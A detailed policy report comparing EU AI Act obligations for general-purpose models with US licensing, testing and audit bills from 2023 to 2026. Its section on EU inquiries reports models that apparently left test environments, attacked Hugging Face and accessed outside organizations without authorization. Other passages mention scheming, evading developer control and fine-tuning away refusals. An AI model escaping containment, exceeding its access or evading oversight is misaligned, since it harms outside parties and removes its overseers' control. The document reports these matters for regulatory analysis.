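The notified-body route is much closer to a licence. The provider cannot legally sell the system without a certificate, and the notified body can refuse it, attach restrictions or withdraw it later. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, after which the provider needs a reassessment. Providers can choose their notified body, which might tempt them to look for a lenient one, but each body must tell the others about certificates it has refused or withdrawn.

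Most notified bodies are not government agencies, but in some cases a public authority is responsible for the decision. A market surveillance authority replaces the notified body for biometric systems intended for the police. When the AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates the work to a notified body. These arrangements are effectively licenses, but they cover only a small part of the high-risk category.

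The Act also has a procedure it calls authorization, but it is meant to speed up a release. A market surveillance authority can allow a system onto its national market before the conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting people's lives.

The Commission could extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other self-assessed areas through a delegated act, without a new statute. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is a serious obstacle while the EU is still setting up the assessment system for biometrics and products.

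Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set no required accuracy, maximum error rate or permitted difference between groups of people, so even when a notified body decides, it has no minimum score from the Act to apply. A single number would make little sense for uses as different as exam scoring and water supply, which is a good reason to leave the figures to standards for particular uses. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. Until these standards and benchmarks exist, two providers of similar hiring programs could set very different pass marks and both declare that they comply.

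## How the EU AI Act singles out the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk products because a model can be among the most capable without making any product high-risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on the model. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce them.

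### High-impact capabilities and the 10²⁵ presumption

A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the law as amended in July 2026. Providers and officials are supposed to assess those capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. A model also has systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet this test.

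Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 could fall short in 2026 without having changed.

Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The article sets no benchmark score. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that this initial threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. Providers can calculate training compute, though how well it tracks capability is disputed.

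For a typical language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, while a model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed it. The count is cumulative, so it also includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

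In principle, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can have high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have to report it. But the Act sets no required score, so providers have little reason to conclude that their smaller models qualify.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the two weeks can begin before the model exists. For example, a company that commits in March to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't wait until training ends in August to notify the Commission.

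The provider can use the notification to argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A provider might show that its training was inefficient and that the model performs far below the current leaders. The provider bears the burden of proof. Article 52 does not suspend the classification while the Commission considers the argument, and it gives the Commission no deadline.

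If a company fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway. It can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
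- training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many tasks it can do without further training
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
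- the number of registered end users

Only the benchmarks and evaluations measure capability directly. The last two criteria measure popularity, so the Commission could designate a fairly ordinary model because a large part of the economy depends on it. The annex doesn't specify the weight of each criterion. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only if it has new and objective reasons.

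### An unchanged threshold and a missing list

The Commission must amend the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. The European Parliament and the Council can object, as they can to changes in the high-risk list.

The Commission has not used this power. The text of July 27, 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, keeps the figure of 10²⁵, and it appears that no one formally proposed changing it in 2026. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models, including some that are well behind the frontier.

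Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection. No list appears to be public as of early December 2026, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which models companies have notified to the Commission, whether any company has successfully rebutted the presumption, or whether any has failed to notify.

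Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, have studied alternatives to relying on compute alone. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) describes six reports from October 2025. They cover how to categorize models, the compute thresholds, the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk, a model's reach as a criterion, and how to account for changes in a model's behavior. The Commission could use this work to add benchmarks to Article 51 or to make the criteria in Annex XIII more precise, but has not yet turned any of it into a binding capability score.

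### Who is responsible for a modified model

The July 2025 guidelines also cover which models count as general-purpose and who counts as their provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a rough indicator, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The provider is normally the developer. But if the developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company becomes the model's provider.

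Under the guidelines, a company that adapts a model somebody else trained becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the modification would have to exceed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

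The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only what it changed. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

The one-third rule keeps thousands of small companies from becoming providers when they fine-tune a model for customer service or translation. But it is a poor measure of danger, because someone who downloads a model's weights and trains it to stop refusing harmful requests needs only a tiny fraction of the original compute, and so would not become a provider either. A test based on how much the model's behavior has changed, a topic the Joint Research Centre studied, could catch this case but would be harder to apply.

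The original developer is exempt from some of the documentation duties if it releases its model as open source, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack. The Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

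The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a framework for managing systemic risk. They must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

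For example, a company might set its lower cyber tier at finding known flaws in small programs and its higher tier at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It would then choose tests to show which tier a new model has reached. It can also consider how the model tends to behave, or an estimate of the likelihood of harm. In its framework, the company must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

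A company can still release a model that reaches a tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, given its safeguards and a safety margin for test errors or safeguard failures. Otherwise, it must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or hold it back, and then assess the risk again.

This is the closest the EU comes to a capability threshold for release, but the company writes the tiers and judges whether its model is safe enough. The Code sets no common threshold, so two signatories could set different ones for the same capability. They have to justify their choices to the AI Office, which makes an obviously lax tier riskier for the company.

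The Code requires the company to have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process or the company can't find anyone qualified. By the time it places the model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report with its test results, its safeguards and the reasons why it considers the risk acceptable. The report must also describe foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The company can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

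Signatories must also decide who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some injuries and property damage.

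Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among those that had signed the Code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on that first list. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. OpenAI later published an account of how its safety practices line up with the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered that account days before enforcement began.

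### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that providers generally have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

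The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.2 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), points out that a company can also be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

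The EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities, before the company agreed in June. Since August, the Commission has been able to compel access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which took effect on August 10, on how providers must open their models to evaluators, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how companies can respond to its preliminary findings.

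Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says it can only impose fines. But WSGR Data Advisor lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the measures available in serious cases. The disagreement comes from the wording in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which says the Commission "may request" that a provider take these steps. So the Commission cannot remove a model itself, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure, which can make keeping the model on the market very expensive.

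Companies can sometimes avoid such a request through a "structured dialogue". If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. The AI Office also prefers to begin with less formal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those don't resolve its concerns.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

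The first serious test of these powers came from incidents during model evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reports that more than 30 AI companies worldwide received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

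The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Scientific Panel contributed questions. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

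Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. It has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

The companies may have a strong defense because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if the model is not yet on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. If the exemption covers the summer's tests, the Article 55 duties did not apply, however serious the consequences were.

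The Act could still apply, because Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is certainly operating outside the laboratory. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called that "not enough for legal certainty" and said lawmakers would have to update the law if the exemption proved that broad. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

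The argument about real-world testing looks weak, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape. The argument about internal use is more promising. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market unless the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its commercial software might not qualify for this exception, whereas one that only runs safety experiments probably would.

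The Commission could also argue that some duties must begin before release. Providers have to notify it as soon as they know a model will meet the threshold, and Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as its use. According to the Bloomberg report, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is easier to make for a model that the company later released. The literal text favors OpenAI and Anthropic if the model left the company only by escaping.

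### Why this is not a license

A company must notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, but it does not have to wait for a reply. It can release the model the day it submits the Model Report, even if no official has read it. The Commission can ask to evaluate a model before its European release, but nothing in the Act makes the release depend on the result. The "pre-release review" that The Next Web says American labs face from the EU is therefore not an approval requirement.

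Unlike a licensing authority, which can block a model by withholding approval, the Commission has to act to stop one. It can request specific safeguards under Article 93 only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model must be "necessary and appropriate".

Much therefore depends on how quickly the Commission can check what companies tell it. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, complains that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for more capacity to verify compute use and test results. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office is seeking outside advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's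 *Call for participants* shows.

If a provider cooperates, it can restrict a model hosted on its own servers within hours. A recall can't remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the best time to intervene is before release. At that stage, the Act relies on the developer's own judgment that the risk is acceptable.

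## US licensing bills and blueprints, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, American senators and an advocacy group drafted several proposals that would have required official permission to release a powerful model. The proposals went further than the EU, but none became law.

### OpenAI and Microsoft ask for licenses

The idea of licensing AI reached Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as self-replication, and independent experts would check whether companies met them.

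Senator Jon Ossoff asked how the law would define what needs a license. Altman answered that training compute would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses instead, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. Most later proposals started with training compute.

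Nine days later, Microsoft published a blueprint that called for licensing highly capable models and the operators of the large data centers that run them. Microsoft runs such data centers itself, so critics soon suspected both companies of wanting rules that would keep competitors out.

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper described three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is available, and models can spread quickly to people who will misuse them. It proposed setting safety standards, requiring developers to report to the government, and creating powers to enforce the standards. The strictest form of enforcement it considered was requiring a license to develop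 or deploy frontier models, which it warned could raise barriers to entry.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, made the first proposal from Congress in September 2023. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), it would have required a license for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. It would therefore have put both of the EU's main categories under a single license.

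An independent body would have issued the licenses. Applicants would have needed programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit applicants, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*, a law firm's summary. People harmed by AI could have sued the companies. But the framework was a page long and set no compute figure, pass mark, deadline or fine. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year.

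### The Romney group's license

The next Senate proposal, introduced in April 2024 by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, was much narrower. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from future models.

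The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024, in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies) would have covered only models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Neither a chess program trained with 10²⁷ operations nor a virus-design model trained with 10²⁵ would have been covered.

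Developers would have had to notify the government before training and get a license before release. The evaluation would have considered only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Officials could have licensed a low-risk model for open-source release and a riskier one for vetted customers or limited public use.

The tiers are sensible because the safest way to release a model depends on what it can do. They would have forced officials to look at capabilities after all. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so an open-source license would have to depend mostly on the harm the model could do without them.

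The senators did not choose a licensing authority. They suggested the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or an interagency body modeled on the committee that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies. They set no penalties and no deadline for a decision.

### The Center for AI Policy's four tiers

The most detailed design came from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit, which posted a complete model bill in March 2024 and promoted it in April. Its press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists permits, hardware monitoring, stricter liability and emergency powers, all under a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, went through the bill section by section and supported most of its core ideas but objected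 to many details.

The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers of concern:

- **Low:** the final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. There are no restrictions.
- **Medium:** the run used at least 10²⁴ FLOP, and the system doesn't belong in a higher tier. The developer must register its training plan and test the system every month.
- **High:** the system has at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or is at or very near the frontier of AI development. The developer needs permits.
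- **Extremely high:** the new agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to decide what deploying such a system would require.

A medium-concern system moves to a higher level of concern if it scores 80% on any of the benchmarks the bill designates. The bill is unusual in using compute to determine which developers have to test, and then using the test results to determine which of them need permission.

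Four kinds of permit cover hardware, training, possession of the model weights, and deployment. Each applies to a particular set of computers or a particular model. A developer must apply again if it substantially changes the model or the group of people who can use it. Developers of specialized tools, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, can use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

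### One model through the permit system

A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is classed as medium-concern. Before training one, a company must register who will do the training, its purpose and location, and the maximum compute it will use. The company must also give the model's final benchmark scores, which it can only guess before training.

In the monthly tests, the model scores 58% on one of the benchmarks in the first month, 71% in the second and 82% in the third. The third score makes the model high-concern, so the company must report the result and stop training. None of the Senate proposals with a compute threshold would have covered this model, because the entire planned training run uses a twentieth of 10²⁶ operations.

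To resume, the company needs permits for the hardware, for the training, and for keeping the weights. In the training application, it describes the most advanced capabilities it intends the model to have, explains why they are safe, and predicts how they will develop. It also needs a plan for what to do if those predictions are wrong, which may include halting completely. Three randomly selected officials, called "AI judges", have 60 days to score the application, with help from private technical evaluators. They approve it on the condition that the company accepts a compute limit and an outside audit.

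After finishing the model, the company applies to deploy it to a specified group of users. The judges look for evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning roughly that it reliably behaves as intended, and consider whether the company could monitor it and shut it down. They also assess whether the model could help with bioweapons or hacking, replicate by itself, or speed up AI development. If they refuse, the company can appeal to a permanent board, which can consider the case from scratch, and then to the courts.

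If the judges handled the four permits one after another and took all the time allowed, the decisions alone would take eight months, though a company might be able to apply for several at once. It would also need more permits after every substantial change, which is a heavy burden for a product that developers update every few weeks.

Training a model after the judges have refused a permit is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for one is a misdemeanor punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz points out that this difference rewards companies for not applying.

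The bigger problem is that a company could spend heavily on a model and then be denied a permit for reasons it could not have predicted. The 80% score determines who needs a permit, but there is no comparable figure for granting one. The agency would write the scoring rules later, and the judges could take the applicant's reputation into account. Mowshowitz also sees a reason for this discretion, since developers could get around a purely technical list of requirements while ignoring its purpose.

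Developers of open-weight models would have had particular difficulty meeting most of the bill's deployment criteria, because they can't trace users, prevent modifications or shut a model down once they have published its weights. The bill does not ban open-weight models, however, and it directs the judges to weigh the benefits of open development.

### From a license to a veto

In December 2024, the Romney group and Senator Maggie Hassan turned their framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill kept almost the same trigger. It covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations, were accessible to users in the United States, and either had general-purpose abilities or were designed to produce biological, chemical, radioactive, nuclear or cyber outputs.

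The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The office would have had a year to design what FedScoop (2024) called a "take-home test", an evaluation that each developer would run on its own model before deploying it.

The evaluation would have tested whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline, which is how well a person can create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. For example, the office might find that volunteers with an internet connection complete 20% of the steps in a simulated attack, and that those who also have the new model complete 50%. The model's contribution would be 30 percentage points. The bill doesn't specify how large an increase is too large. It leaves that to "standardized rubrics" for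 assessing whether the developer's safeguards are sufficient.

The volunteers in the baseline group could use any AI below the threshold. As cheaper models improved, the baseline would rise, and a new model would have to be more dangerous to exceed it. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much danger one release adds, but a gradual increase in risk across many models could go unnoticed.

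After receiving the results, the under secretary could choose to start a review of at most 90 days. The under secretary could then prohibit deployment if the model posed national security risks that were not sufficiently mitigated. The company could ask for another review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days for each.

The license had therefore become a power to veto deployment. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, says there would be a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't use that phrase, but it has this effect because it forbids deploying only those models that the under secretary has prohibited. It doesn't require developers to wait for the review to finish, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Without a waiting period, a company could have published its model's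 weights before any prohibition was issued.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. The maximum fine for breaking any of the rules would have been $1 million a day.

### Compulsory testing with no pass mark

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days, and developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part. It dropped the independent licensing body that the two senators had proposed in 2023.

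The department could demand a system's code, training data and weights. It would test for risks including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the system's designers or operators. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safeguards, but could release the system even if the report found serious risks.

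The bill covers developers as soon as they take steps to start a training run, so the department could request information before there is a model to test. But the bill doesn't define "participate," so one Secretary of Energy might require developers to finish the tests before release, while another might accept a signed form.

S. 2938 would fine a company that releases a model illegally at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum fine in the 2024 bill. S. 2938 does not include prison sentences.

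The bill defers the decision on licensing. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

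### Who could move the threshold

| Proposal | Trigger | Test | Decider | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose model, or high-risk use | Pre-deployment testing; possible audit | Independent body | None | Not specified |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus type of model | Evaluation of safeguards | Undecided | None | Not specified |
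| Center for AI Policy's bill, 2024 | 10²⁴ FLOP for monthly tests; capability for permits | Benchmarks, then a scored application | Three AI judges | 60 days | Up to 25 years in prison |
| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, plus type of model and US access | Government-designed, run by the developer | Under secretary of commerce | 90 days, if there is a review | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day |
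| S. 2938, 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Government testing | Nobody; taking part is enough | None | At least $1 million a day |

Of these proposals, only S. 2938 has a trigger based on compute alone. The Romney group added a condition on the type of model, which mainly excludes large but narrow systems. Only the Center for AI Policy used a measured score to decide who needs permission.

It was also the only one to give the regulator real power to move the threshold. The agency would have reviewed the criteria for high-concern systems every year and corrected any that were inadequate. It could have put urgent rules into effect without the usual delay for congressional review, though Congress could still have overturned them. Courts could have weakened a stricter definition only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

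The model bill went further still in a clause on rules that Congress had rejected. Federal law stops an agency from reissuing such a rule in substantially the same form, but the clause would have counted a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence had changed by at least 20%. Even Mowshowitz wanted to remove this clause, which would have let the agency replace a rejected limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with one of 1.2 × 10²⁴.

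The Senate's bills, by contrast, required Congress to approve any change to the definition. Under the 2024 bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes every two years, based on what models could do. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. Both bills would probably have kept the 10²⁶ figure for years, even if developers had learned to build dangerous models with much less compute.

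### Why none of them passed

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework never became a licensing bill. The Romney group sent its framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, which then published a roadmap in May 2024 that left the details to the committees. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which wanted licensing for advanced systems, warned that this approach could delay legislation until it was too late. The Romney group introduced its bill on December 19, 2024, 15 days before that Congress ended and Romney retired. The bill expired with that Congress, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

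The Center for AI Policy's bill had no congressional sponsors when the group launched it, according to a Politico report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). S. 2938 has two sponsors, but LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. S. 2938 will expire in January 2027.

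Poor timing explains only part of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic political shift, in which a federal government worried about overregulation opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The states were converging on a milder approach of requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. By the time S. 2938 appeared, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and a bill that gave officials control over releases would have needed the signature of a president who was moving away from such controls.

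The sponsors had also been scaling back their proposals. The Romney group replaced its proposed license with a veto within eight months, and Blumenthal and Hawley replaced theirs with a compulsory test within two years. The Center for AI Policy kept its permits but applied them to far fewer companies. Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a second model bill that exempted developers spending less than $1 billion on training. For comparison, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.4 million on chips that rent for $2 an hour and perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Under the new bill, independent auditors would examine the safeguards, and a federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit.

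The companies' positions changed the most. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. Two months later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Microsoft president Brad Smith focused his testimony at the same hearing on infrastructure, skills and exports.

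OpenAI has since returned to the idea of federal rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of cyberattacks, biological misuse and early signs that AI is accelerating its own development. According to a commentary of the same title by Khan (2026), the proposed measures include evaluations, transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on government purchasing. OpenAI now describes more serious dangers than Altman did in 2023, when the models were much weaker, but its main proposals are closer to the audit and reporting bills of 2026 than to the license he asked for.

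## US laws and bills built on audits, reports and blocking powers

American lawmakers have made more progress with rules that leave the release decision to the developer. Three states have enacted such rules, and the main federal texts of 2026 add outside checks and a government power to step in. This section compares them using a hypothetical company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and finds in its own tests that the model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The laws and bills differ on whether the company may release the model and who could stop the release.

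### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It would not have created a license. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

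Even after the worrying test result, the company could have argued that its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. The company would have made that judgment first, and the state's attorney general could then have sued for damages or asked a court to stop the release. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year.

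Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and their work became the California report on frontier AI policy. He signed a milder law on September 29, 2025.

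### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is also a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

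The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
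- evade the control of its developer or user

Because the harm must come from one incident, a model that helped criminals commit thousands of small frauds would not meet the definition, even if the losses totaled $10 billion.

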